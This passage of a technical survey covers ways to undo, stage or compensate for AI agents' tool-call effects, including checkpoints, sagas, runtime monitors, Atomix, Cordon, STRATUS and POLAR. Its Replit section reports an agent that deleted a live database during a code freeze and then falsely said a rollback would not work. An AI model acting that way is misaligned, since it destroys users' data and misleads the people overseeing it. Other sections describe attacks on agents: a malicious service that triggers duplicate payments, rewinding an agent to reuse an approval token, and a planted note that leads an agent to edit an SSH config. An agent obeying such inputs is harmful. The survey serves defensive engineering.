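If a colleague has since changed the status to "disputed", the condition matches no row and the update leaves the colleague's entry in place. Waghmare and Sufi tested conditional updates of this kind in SQLite. The updates restored the old value when only other rows had changed, and did nothing when somebody had changed the same row. When the researchers skipped such a check and dropped a table the agent had created, they also deleted a row that another person had added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so comparing it with the snapshot would have indicated success.

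The result was even worse with Git. The undo command was "go back one commit", but a contributor had committed after the agent did, so it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

For numbers, Gray suggests logging the change rather than the old value. Suppose the company's unpaid invoices total $20,000, the agent's entry reduces this to $15,200, and a colleague then adds an invoice for $3,000, which makes $18,200. Restoring the old total would lose the new invoice, while adding back $4,800 gives the correct total of $23,000. The method works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the method would generalise.

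Undoing actions is harder when several agents work at once. Users of the code editor Cursor have reported that returning one agent to a checkpoint also reversed the work of others. To address this kind of fault, *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving every task an identifier that is passed to each system the task touches, so that an abort reverses only that task's changes.

The experiments on files and databases used small artificial examples and made one change at a time. They don't show what happens if a colleague saves the file during the restoration.

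### Why restoring the agent can repeat the payment

Many agent frameworks can also save and restore the agent itself, including its conversation and its place in the task. Such a checkpoint is useful after a crash, but it covers only the agent's own state. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which an agent transfers $500 to Bob and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid and pays Bob again.

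If a program sends a bank the same request twice with the same reference number, the bank ignores the second. This works for ordinary programs, which repeat a request exactly. But a language model writes the request afresh after its saved state is restored, and here it generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the two requests as separate transfers. Making the model always choose its most likely output does not fully solve the problem, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

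Zheng and colleagues tested restoring saved state, using simulated services and the coding agent Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B. All ten restorations led to a duplicate transfer, while ten runs without a restoration produced none. They also found reports of repeated or leftover side effects in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

Restoring a checkpoint can also give an agent back a permission it has already used. In another of their scenarios, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the token and directs it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature. A server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt.

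The purchasing company could make the same mistake the next morning if it responds to the missing approval by restoring the agent to its 09:00 state. The invoice would then appear unpaid to the agent, which might send another $4,800.

Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After the agent's saved state is restored, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the program returns the recorded answer without running the call again. If the recipient or the amount has changed, the program blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not built the program when they published, and they note that the second model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends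 the idea by formally specifying what should happen when an agent resumes. It tests five frameworks against the specification and provides a working repair.

### Undoing a failed repair in STRATUS

Restoration works better if one system controls everything the agent can change and the verdict comes quickly. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a set of agents that repair failures in cloud services under roughly these conditions. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses the attempt if it makes matters worse. The measure of "worse" is a severity score:

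```
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service agreements + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the severity afterwards is no higher than before, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. In one of the paper's examples, a repair first raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

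STRATUS keeps a stack with an entry for each command, which records the earlier state of whatever the command changed. Its undo agent takes the entries off one by one and restores those states, without making any decisions of its own. The cloud platform, Kubernetes, continually adjusts the running system to match a written description, so the agent can undo a change by giving it the old description. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

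Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never rises above its initial level. The proof assumes that undoing restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. It also does not cover what happens during a repair, when customers who use the service while the severity is 30 still experience the failure.

On AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS with the model GPT-4o solved 9 of 13 repair problems, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

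| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2% |
| Several attempts without undoing | 23.1% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% |

The lower two rows differ by one problem out of 13. The gap to the complete version is much larger, which suggests that retrying seldom helps unless the system first undoes the failed attempt. On ITBench, a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight ITBench problems, however, it relied on the simulated fault disappearing after a restart, whereas a real misconfiguration would persist.

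*SREGym* (2026), a later benchmark, tested STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and counted a problem as solved only if the whole task succeeded, including the diagnosis. STRATUS's success rate was 63.7% on familiar problems and 17.9% on types of failure the benchmark introduced. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, fell to 28.2% and 15.4% on the new failures. An undo agent reduces the harm from failed attempts, but it cannot supply the right diagnosis.

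STRATUS can measure the severity as soon as a repair ends, while no other agent is allowed to make changes. The payment rule takes a day to return a result, and the company can't realistically lock its ledger for that long.

### Looking for a way back before the call

Before an agent's tool call runs, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse its effects, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. The search relies on a hand-written Datalog table of how each tool's effects can be reversed. Each entry has a weight between 0 and 1 for how confident the table's author is in it.

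An action with an exact inverse scores its full weight, as does one that is reversible under a condition that currently holds. A compensation loses weight in proportion to what it leaves behind, such as a fee. An action that uses something up or has an effect outside the system scores zero. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80.

For the supplier payment, the entries might look like this, with the $150 fee as a loss of about 3%:

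```
ledger update   exact inverse, weight 1.00               1.00
payment         refund, weight 0.95, loss 0.03           0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92
email           effect outside the company               0
```

If the agent proposed all three actions together, the score would be zero because of the email. If it proposed them one at a time, the system would allow the first two. The 0.92 depends entirely on the author's belief that the supplier will give a refund, since the system never tests the reversal.

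Kang and colleagues tested the system with six models on the three parts of τ²-Bench, which cover an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and part. For the airline, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest models lost 0.07 and 0.12. Most scores for the shop fell, by as much as 0.24.

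The losses in the shop plausibly occurred because the calls POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls across the three domains, and nobody has checked how many would have done harm.

The gains for the airline may not come from the search. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline table contains none, so the system blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. For a weak agent on these tasks, blocking almost every change worked about as well as searching for a way to undo it.

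### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent violated this rule as soon as it ran the command, regardless of what happened afterward.

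The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and the data was recovered. LatestLY reproduces a post of 18 July in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. Nolan writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Vanlightly, an engineer, writes that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice. A Fast Company article, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. Nolan does not report whether every record was recovered.

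The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide at the time already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin told Nolan that he should have challenged the agent's statement. A company in the same position should check the platform's backups directly, because a language model may wrongly say that data can be restored or that it can't.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system, according to Nolan. Under the current procedure, described in Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves databases unchanged by default. The user can choose to include the development database, but must restore the live one separately to an earlier point in time. Only people who can already edit the database can restore it, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, which corresponds to the second condition for exact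 restoration.

The history used for these restorations also expires. Neon, which supplies the databases, typically keeps it for up to seven days. Lemkin noticed the deletion almost at once, but someone who discovered a similar loss two weeks later might find that the data really couldn't be restored, as the agent had claimed.

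## Holding effects back until the verdict settles

A backup could not recall the agent's email to the supplier or bring back the $4,800. A system can instead delay the release of effects like these, which is called staging. The agent works as usual while the system keeps the effects in a private copy or a queue. If a manager approves the payment at 15:00, the system sends the money then. If nobody has approved it by 09:02 the next morning, the system deletes the request, so no refund is needed.

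*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes enforcement, in which a monitor prevents a violation, from adaptation, in which the monitor may let the violation happen and then limits its effects. Staging an action's effects until the verdict settles is a form of enforcement, and a refund is closer to adaptation. With staging, the supplier waits as long for the money as it would if the payment needed approval first, but the agent can draft the email and start on the next invoice in the meantime.

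### Monitors that can delay an action

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can change a program's actions as well as stop them. They compare four kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | Powers | What it can do about the payment at 09:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | Pay at once or end the run |
| Suppression automaton | Halt, or drop an action | Drop the payment, but not bring it back after an approval |
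| Insertion automaton | Halt, or add actions | Add the missing approval, if it could forge one |
| Edit automaton | Halt, drop or add | Drop the payment now and add it again at 15:00 |

A good monitor's output must always obey the rule (soundness), and the monitor must preserve the meaning of the program's actions when they already obey it (transparency). A monitor that can only halt the agent can't meet both conditions here. Letting the payment through breaks the rule if no manager approves, while halting the agent stops a run that an approval at 15:00 would have made acceptable.

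This is an instance of a general limit. As Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) recount, Schneider showed that monitors that respond by halting the program can enforce only safety rules. *Edit Automata* treats every finite run as complete, so a rule is a safety rule only if no continuation can repair a run that breaks it. A run that stops at 09:03 breaks the payment rule, but an approval would repair it, so the payment rule isn't a safety rule in this sense. (It is one under the definition Ciccone and colleagues use, because the deadline makes every violation show up eventually.)

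An edit automaton has no such limit. It can hold every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, and then release everything it has held, in the original order. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this enforces any rule that a computer can check on finite runs, provided that the delay doesn't change what the actions mean. On the payment, counting the 24 hours from the agent's request, it works like this:

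| Time | Event | Does the sequence so far obey the rule? | What the monitor releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:01 | The agent updates the ledger | Yes | The ledger update |
| 09:02 | The agent requests the payment | No | Nothing |
| 09:03 | The agent writes the email | No | Nothing |
| 15:00, in one continuation | A manager approves | Yes | The payment, then the email |
| 09:02 the next day, in the other | The window closes | No, and it never will | Nothing |

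The method also works for the version of the rule without a deadline, which no monitor can decide on a finite trace. The monitor holds the money until a manager approves, indefinitely if necessary, so it doesn't have to determine whether approval will ever come.

This simple method has two serious faults. The ledger shows the invoice as paid from 09:01 although the money is still in the company's account, because the rule doesn't connect the ledger entry to the payment. And once the window has closed, the monitor never releases anything again, not even next week's properly approved payments, because the full sequence will always contain the breach.

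The monitor avoids both faults if it groups the actions that belong together and judges each group separately. Ligatti and colleagues do this for a small market in which customers take apples and pay for them. The monitor holds whichever action comes first and releases both once the other follows. A customer who has paid may browse before taking the apples. If a customer takes apples and doesn't pay immediately, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

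### The placeholder problem

An agent usually reads the result of one call before it chooses the next, but while a monitor is holding a payment, the monitor has no result from the bank to pass on.

Ligatti and colleagues also define a stricter kind of enforcement, in which the monitor must let each acceptable action through before it considers the next one. Under that definition, if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four monitors can enforce exactly the safety rules. The extra power of an edit automaton therefore comes entirely from being allowed to delay actions. They add that the stricter definition is often the right one for interactive programs that need an answer before they can continue, which describes most agents.

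In later slides, Ligatti says that the edit-automata model doesn't include the results that actions return. Even a program that reads a line and prints it falls outside the model, because what it prints depends on what it read. Ligatti concludes that "arbitrary postponement is normally unrealistic".

*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) replaces edit automata with monitors that handle both actions and their results. These monitors must respond to each action before they receive the next one, so they cannot collect actions and decide later. They are weaker than edit automata but stronger than monitors that only halt. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) showed that these monitors can enforce every safety rule and some others.

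The monitor may supply the result itself. In one of Ligatti's examples, a program tries to shut down the computer, and the monitor first asks the user to confirm. If the user cancels, the monitor returns an empty result and the program carries on. A monitor for the purchasing agent could likewise return "queued" at 09:02. The agent could then continue, but all its later steps would rely on a placeholder instead of the bank's confirmation.

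### How Atomix decides when to release an effect

Atomix, the system with the holiday-booking agent, combines grouped actions with placeholder answers. A small program called an adapter stands in front of each tool and assigns every effect to a class:

| Class | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent receives | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, possibly at a cost | Hotel reservation, database write | Immediately | The real result | Atomix compensates |
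| Bufferable | Write to a local file | At commit | A note that the effect is staged | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer | At commit | A note that the call is queued | Atomix discards it |

With these labels, the ledger update would happen at 09:01, while the payment and the email would wait. Anyone who opened the ledger in the meantime would see the invoice marked as paid before the payment had been made. The company could avoid this by having the ledger's adapter stage the update too.

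A transaction in Atomix goes through six steps:

1. The system opens the transaction and gives it a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in the order.
2. The adapters record every resource that the transaction reads or may change.
3. When all its calls have returned, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) seals the transaction. Any later addition aborts it.
4. The transaction waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished.
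5. Atomix checks whether anything the transaction read has changed, and runs the company's own check if there is one.
6. Atomix releases the held effects, or aborts and compensates for the effects that have already happened.

The condition in step 4 is a comparison of numbers:

```
frontier(r) ≥ e(T)    for every resource r that T reads or may change
```

Here `e(T)` is the highest epoch recorded in transaction `T`. The orchestrator raises `frontier(r)` to a given number only after every transaction with a lower number has finished with resource `r`.

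Suppose one agent is changing the supplier's bank details in transaction 7 while another prepares the $4,800 payment in transaction 8:

```
                           frontier(supplier record)    can 8 proceed?
transaction 7 is open      7                            no,  7 < 8
transaction 7 is finished  8                            yes, 8 ≥ 8
```

By then, transaction 8 may contain the old account number. Atomix keeps a version number for each resource, so in step 5 it detects that the supplier record has changed, aborts the payment and tries again with the new details.

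By default, Atomix doesn't check whether the manager has approved the payment. The frontier indicates only whether other agents have finished, so Atomix would release the payment soon after 09:03 even without approval. The company has to supply the approval rule as its own check in step 5. When Mohammadi and colleagues tried 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all of them without such a check and none with it. The check can only pass or abort a transaction, so it can't return an inconclusive verdict. To give the manager the full 24 hours, the orchestrator would have to delay its commit request until the approval arrives or the window closes.

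### What Atomix's tests show

Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail at random while an agent worked on 30 shop tasks from τ-bench. When each call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Six other methods, including compensation without staging, completed between 0% and 7%. Checkpoint replay, which restores the saved state and runs the calls again, completed 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. This evidence gives little reason to prefer Atomix to replay if failing calls are the only problem.

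The difference appears when an effect is irreversible. In another test, the agent's workflow included sending a real message to an outside recipient, and the transaction then failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or outdated information. The message should not have gone out in any of these 500 runs.

| Method | Messages sent in error, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensation after the effect | 400 |
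| Atomix with the wrong label on the message | 300 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the right label | 0 |

Atomix sent no messages in error, and it did not do this by blocking everything, since every method delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid runs. Two older techniques also sent none in error, but they needed roughly 50 and 30 lines of special code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

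The 300 messages show how much the method depends on its labels. If an adapter describes an email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately. In a separate test of 200 runs, wrong labels released 17 irreversible effects. Listing too few resources was worse, leading to 66 conflicts between agents. Listing too many caused no errors but would make unrelated transactions wait. Such errors may be common in practice, since the reviewer of Waghmare and Sufi's registry often disagreed with its draft labels.

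Even correct labels do not guarantee that two irreversible effects happen together. Atomix would release the payment before the email, so if the mail server kept rejecting the email, the money would already be gone. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no program above the tools can prevent this, because banks and mail servers don't offer a joint commit.

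### Cordon: a private copy and an outbox

*Cordon* targets breaches spread over several steps, like the two $900 payments on one invoice. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on the repair and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the message may disclose the key. A filter that searches the message for the key could miss an encoded version. Cordon instead records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, and blocks the message if the channel isn't authorised to receive secrets.

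Until the task is complete, Cordon keeps its effects in two places. Changes to files go into shadow state, a private copy that the agent's later reads also use, so the agent sees its own edits and nobody else does. External actions go into an outbox, a queue that records each action's destination, origin and approval. For the supplier payment, the outbox might contain:

```
action    destination        derived from            approval      status
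payment   supplier's bank    invoice 117             missing       pending
email     supplier           invoice 117, payment    not needed    pending
```

Cordon then checks the whole task against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. An approval applies to one action, one destination and a limited time, so the manager's approval of this payment could not release money to another account.

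An outbox that has to last overnight must also survive a restart. Cordon writes a manifest, a list of everything it is about to release, before it commits. After a crash, its next move depends on how far the transaction had got:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record of any step having run | Aborts |
| Partly executed | Asks a person to review it |
| Under validation | Validates it again |
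| About to commit | Compares the files with the manifest, then finishes or rolls back |
| External action already sent | Does not send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

The last row addresses the failure that Zheng and colleagues found, in which a restored agent paid Bob twice. Cordon keeps the outbox outside the agent's own memory, so restoring the agent doesn't erase the record of the payment.

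The main test used 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in advance, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one, a setup note led the agent to run a routine-looking helper command that would have added data to a sensitive SSH configuration file, but the change appeared in the private copy before it could reach the real file.

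The result is less decisive than it looks, because Cordon's developers built the workflows and adapters themselves and chose five kinds of risk that a task-level check is well placed to catch. The figure of 14 also combines nine separate defences, each tried on five workflows, so a company that used several of them together might have stopped more. Cordon did not lower the agent's scores on small selections of ordinary tasks. The agent scored 87.5% on τ-bench without Cordon and 90.0% with it, and 100% both times on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

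The developers also compared Cordon's rollback with three ways of undoing changes in Git. They used five scripted failures, with 15 trials per method, and then checked whether the agent could continue its task:

| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
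| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then delete untracked files | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's first two methods left untracked files behind. Deleting these files solved most of the problem but did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon can roll back quickly because it only discards a private copy, but it has to prepare that copy in advance. It took 179 milliseconds from the failed step to the end of the check, compared with 100 to 111 for Git. These differences are small compared with the time a language model needs to respond.

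Approvals add more time. When every approval Cordon requested was granted, the average workflow took 31.35 seconds, up from 25.55 without Cordon. Those approvals evidently came within seconds. If a request went out shortly after 9:00 and a manager answered at 15:00, the workflow would take almost six hours longer. No experiment on Cordon or Atomix covers a wait that long.

### Where holding back fails

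Staging stops working when a later step needs the real result. Suppose the supplier issues a tracking number only after receiving the money, and the agent needs that number to book a delivery slot. The placeholder contains no tracking number, so the agent has to stop or invent one. Atomix avoids part of this problem by making refundable reservations immediately, which gives the agent real confirmations. A company can try to put irreversible actions at the end of the task, where nothing else depends on them.

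A system can also refuse the call and explain why. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for agents that blocks irreversible calls while related information is still provisional. Its example is a refund that depends on whether an order is eligible. Until the memory accepts or rejects that information, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and can try again later. A refusal interrupts the agent more than a placeholder does, but it makes the agent less likely to tell a customer that the refund is on its way.

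With a long deadline, the agent finishes at 09:03 but the payment may have to wait until the next morning, and the supplier may charge interest or stop delivering. In Atomix, an open transaction also holds up every later transaction that uses the same resources. If the adapter lists the company's bank account as a resource, one unapproved invoice could delay all the company's payments for a day. If it lists only the invoice, other payments can go ahead, but Atomix will no longer detect when two payments together exceed the balance.

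Like FORGE, Atomix controls only the calls that pass through it. Cordon runs commands in a restricted copy of the workspace with network access off by default, which covers scripts that a check of individual calls would miss. It either blocks unsupported tools or records that their effects are outside its control. Browsers are especially hard for a system that labels effects, because the same kind of click can open a page or confirm a payment.

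Facts may also change while an effect is waiting. The supplier might close its bank account at noon, three hours before the manager approves the payment. Atomix would detect an update that another agent made to the supplier's record through Atomix, but an employee's direct edit to the database does not change Atomix's version number. The system would then send the approved payment to the closed account. To prevent this, it has to read the supplier's record again when it releases the payment.

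The labels can also go out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MemTX gives each tool a fixed label, even though a refund, for example, may be reversible only until it settles.

### Rehearsing an action in a simulated copy

Some systems try an action on a simulation first and then perform it for real. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, which does this for repairs to online services. A language model proposes repairs from a list of five types, such as restarting a service or returning to an earlier configuration. GuardedAct applies each proposal to a simplified copy of the system that replays the last five minutes of recorded activity. It then estimates the damage to nearby services, giving busier services more weight, and calculates a score:

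```
confidence = 1 − (damage / worst damage among the proposals) × (1 − reversibility)
```

GuardedAct performs a repair if its score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. For example, a restart has a reversibility of 0.10. If it would cause half as much damage as the worst proposal, its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person decides.

The formula can let harmful actions pass. The damage ratio can't exceed 1, so the score can't fall below the reversibility value. Returning to an earlier configuration has a reversibility of 0.90, so it always passes, however much damage the simulation predicts. The score is also relative to the other proposals, so a harmful restart can pass if the alternatives are much worse.

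In 500 trials with five kinds of fault, repairs damaged 5.2% of healthy services under GuardedAct, compared with 25.6% when a language model carried out its repairs directly. The system recovered in 87.4% of trials with GuardedAct and 64.0% without it. The simulation added about eight seconds per action, and people had to review 35% of the actions. The list of permitted repairs accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage, lowering the share of damaged services to 14.2% without any simulation.

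Cai and colleagues note that the copy can't reproduce everything that happens in a live system, and that it relies on a complete map of which services depend on which. Cordon's private copy of the files carries less of this risk, because the files it checks are the ones it later puts in place. GuardedAct has to repeat the repair on the real system, where the outcome may differ.

A rehearsal helps most when the rule concerns an action's consequences, such as a rule that a repair must not slow down other services. The rehearsal can then produce a likely verdict before anything real has changed. It would help little with the supplier payment, because a simulated bank would accept the $4,800 and show a lower balance but couldn't show whether a manager will approve the payment by the next morning.

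## Compensating transactions and sagas for tool calls

Once the bank has sent the $4,800, neither a snapshot nor a queue can bring the money back. The company needs a new action for each effect it wants to reverse, and it must run these actions in a sensible order. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a scheme for this in 1987, which they called a saga. They meant it for database work that runs too long for a single transaction to block others until it finishes.

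### The saga and its guarantee

A saga splits a long task into steps, T1 to Tn. Each step Ti commits separately and has a compensation Ci that makes up for its effects. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents and uses a trip as an example. The agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. Each compensation cancels a booking under the terms of the airline, hotel or railway.

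The saga guarantees that a run ends in one of two ways:

```
T1, T2, ..., Tn                      every step runs
T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1     the first j steps run, then their compensations
```

Here Tj is the last step that committed. If the Cologne hotel is full, j is 3, so the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outward flight. The failed step needs no compensation because each step is its own transaction and leaves no effects if it fails.

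That assumption is unreliable for tool calls. The hotel's server may confirm the room but lose the connection before its reply arrives. In *Agent libOS*, a design for the software that runs agents, Zhang (2026) holds that a timeout or a missing reply is never evidence that a call did not run. Such a call has a third outcome, "unknown", and the system should check with the hotel before deciding whether there is a fourth booking to cancel.

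Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system completes the task by retrying the failed step or finding another way to do it. For example, if a second hotel in Cologne has a room, the system can book it without cancelling anything. Authors use these terms differently. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, reserve "backward" for methods that return to an earlier correct state, so they count compensation as forward recovery. They also stress that a perfect rollback removes all evidence of an action, whereas compensation leaves it on the record. Even if a bank returns a transfer without a fee, the account's history shows both the original transfer and its return.

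An ordinary transaction hides its changes from everyone else until it commits. A saga commits at every step, so other people can see the intermediate states and act on them. The Berlin hotel may turn away another guest while the agent looks for a train. But the hotel doesn't have to keep its booking system locked while the agent plans the rest of the trip.

Reversing the steps is simple if the agent makes one call at a time. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, gives a computer-checked proof for a saga that waits for each external call to finish before issuing the next. But agents often make several calls at once. Khan found that in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, the effects of these calls could occur in a different order from the calls themselves. A second model in the paper allows overlapping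 calls but releases each effect only after all earlier calls have finished. If three calls, listed in the order issued, finish after 5, 2 and 3 seconds, all three effects appear at 5 seconds. This restores the order, but only for effects that the system can hold back.

### Undoing the supplier payment

The company's three steps form a saga. When the approval window closes at 09:02 the next day, the compensations run from the last step to the first:

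| Step | What the agent did | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | Emailed the supplier to confirm | C3: email a correction | The supplier has read both messages |
| T2 | Paid $4,800 | C2: request a refund | The $150 fee |
| T1 | Marked the invoice as paid | C1: add a reversing ledger entry | Both entries stay in the books |

The ledger is updated last, so the invoice stays marked as paid for as long as the supplier has the money, even if the supplier refuses a refund. The correction goes out before the refund arrives, so the company can say only that the payment lacked approval and that it is asking for the money back.

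Because of the fee, the supplier returns only $4,650. If the last step only reversed the $4,800 entry, the company's books would show $150 more than its bank balance. The system also has to record the fee as an expense, and it learns the amount only from the result of C2. A compensation may therefore need the results of other compensations, as well as the details of the action it reverses.

### Repeated and failed compensations

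Suppose the recovery program requests the refund at 09:05 and crashes before it records a reply. After the restart, it has no record of whether the supplier received the request. If it doesn't resend the request, the company may lose $4,650. The program can safely resend it only if two requests have the same effect as one, a property called idempotence.

Setting an invoice's status to "unpaid" is idempotent, but adding $4,800 to a balance twice adds $9,600. A fixed reference number prevents this if the recipient ignores duplicates. The recovery program should create and store the number before it sends the first request, so that a language model can't invent a new one on the second attempt, as the agent that paid Bob twice did. A reference number can't stop a second correction email from reaching the supplier, but a duplicate email does little harm.

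The saga's guarantee also assumes that every compensation eventually succeeds. Retrying helps if the supplier's server is down, but not if the supplier refuses to pay. A person then has to take over, because no further compensation is available. Khan's proof does not cover idempotence, timeouts or partly failed recoveries, so whoever builds the system has to handle them.

### When other people have used the result

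By the next morning, other people may have relied on the payment. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) studies what makes a compensation correct in this situation and describes a range of correct compensations, from a plain undo to special procedures written for one application.

One way to test whether a compensation leaves other people's work intact is to compare two histories. Let T be the original action, D the work others did after it, and C the compensation:

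```
T, D, C     should end in the same state as     D alone
```

If the two end states match, the other transactions have the same result as if T had never happened. Colombo and Pace use dependent bank transfers to show how this can fail. T pays €100 into account A, and D then moves €90 from A to account B. The compensation C takes the €100 back out of A.

| Opening balance of A | A after T, D and C | A after D alone | Is D intact? |
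|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | €110 | €110 | Yes |
| €0 | −€90 | €0, because the bank refuses D | No |

In the second case, A holds only €10 when the compensation starts, so the bank may well refuse it too. The compensation is the same in both rows, but the outcome depends on whether D needed the money from T, which the developer of a payment tool can't know in advance.

If the supplier shipped goods because it had been paid, it is in the second position, and the company needs a procedure specific to this case. For a wrong shipment, Colombo and Pace suggest booking a return shipment and then a new one to the right address.

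### Where an agent's compensations come from

In a conventional saga, a programmer writes every step and its compensation in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so somebody has to attach a compensation to each tool instead. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for agent frameworks that logs tool calls and reverses them after a failure. The add-on looks for a tool's compensation in three places.

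The first is a configuration written by the agent's developer. It might pair `book_flight` with `cancel_flight` and specify that the cancellation needs the confirmation number returned by the booking. The hand-written tables in POLAR and the adapters in Atomix serve much the same purpose.

If there is no such entry, RAC checks the tool's own description. Perera and colleagues propose an extra field for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools:

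```
"annotations": { "x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight" }
```

The tool's developer adds this field once, and every agent that uses the tool can find it. The field would fill a gap in the standard MCP hints, but it can only name another tool on the same server. The company's payment tool would probably belong to its bank, while the refund has to come from the supplier, so the field could not describe the compensation for the $4,800 payment.

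If both places are empty, RAC uses a language model to choose a compensation from the available tools and work out its inputs from the log. This requires no preparation, but the model can choose badly. For example, it might pair `send_email` with `delete_email`, which removes only the sender's copy.

Perera and colleagues used the model's choices by default and repeated some tests with hand-written pairs. On REALM-Bench, a set of planning problems, both versions succeeded in every run. On two of the five problems, the hand-written version carried out about six and three compensations per run, while the version using the model's choices carried out none. Perera and colleagues don't explain the difference. These tests were also an easy case for a language model, because the toolset already included tools for undoing the others.

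### SagaLLM: compensations in the plan

SagaLLM prepares its compensations before it acts. A language model drafts a plan, the user approves it, and a model then turns the plan into a program in which each step has a compensation. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations of the completed steps, starting with the most recent. Separate agents check the results as the program runs, and a failed check can also trigger the compensations.

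The system also records which steps depend on which. Each entry has the form (a, b, c), meaning that step b depends on step a under condition c. If the traveller's train is cancelled, the system can use these entries to find the affected bookings and replan only that part of the trip.

Chang and Geng tested language models in March 2025 on four scheduling problems from their own benchmark, REALM-Bench. In one, a driver has to collect friends from an airport before a wedding, and at 1:00 an accident triples the travel times. DeepSeek R1 responded with a schedule in which the driver left for the airport after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that has to repair a task can lose track of what has already happened, which is a good reason to keep the log outside the model, as SagaLLM does.

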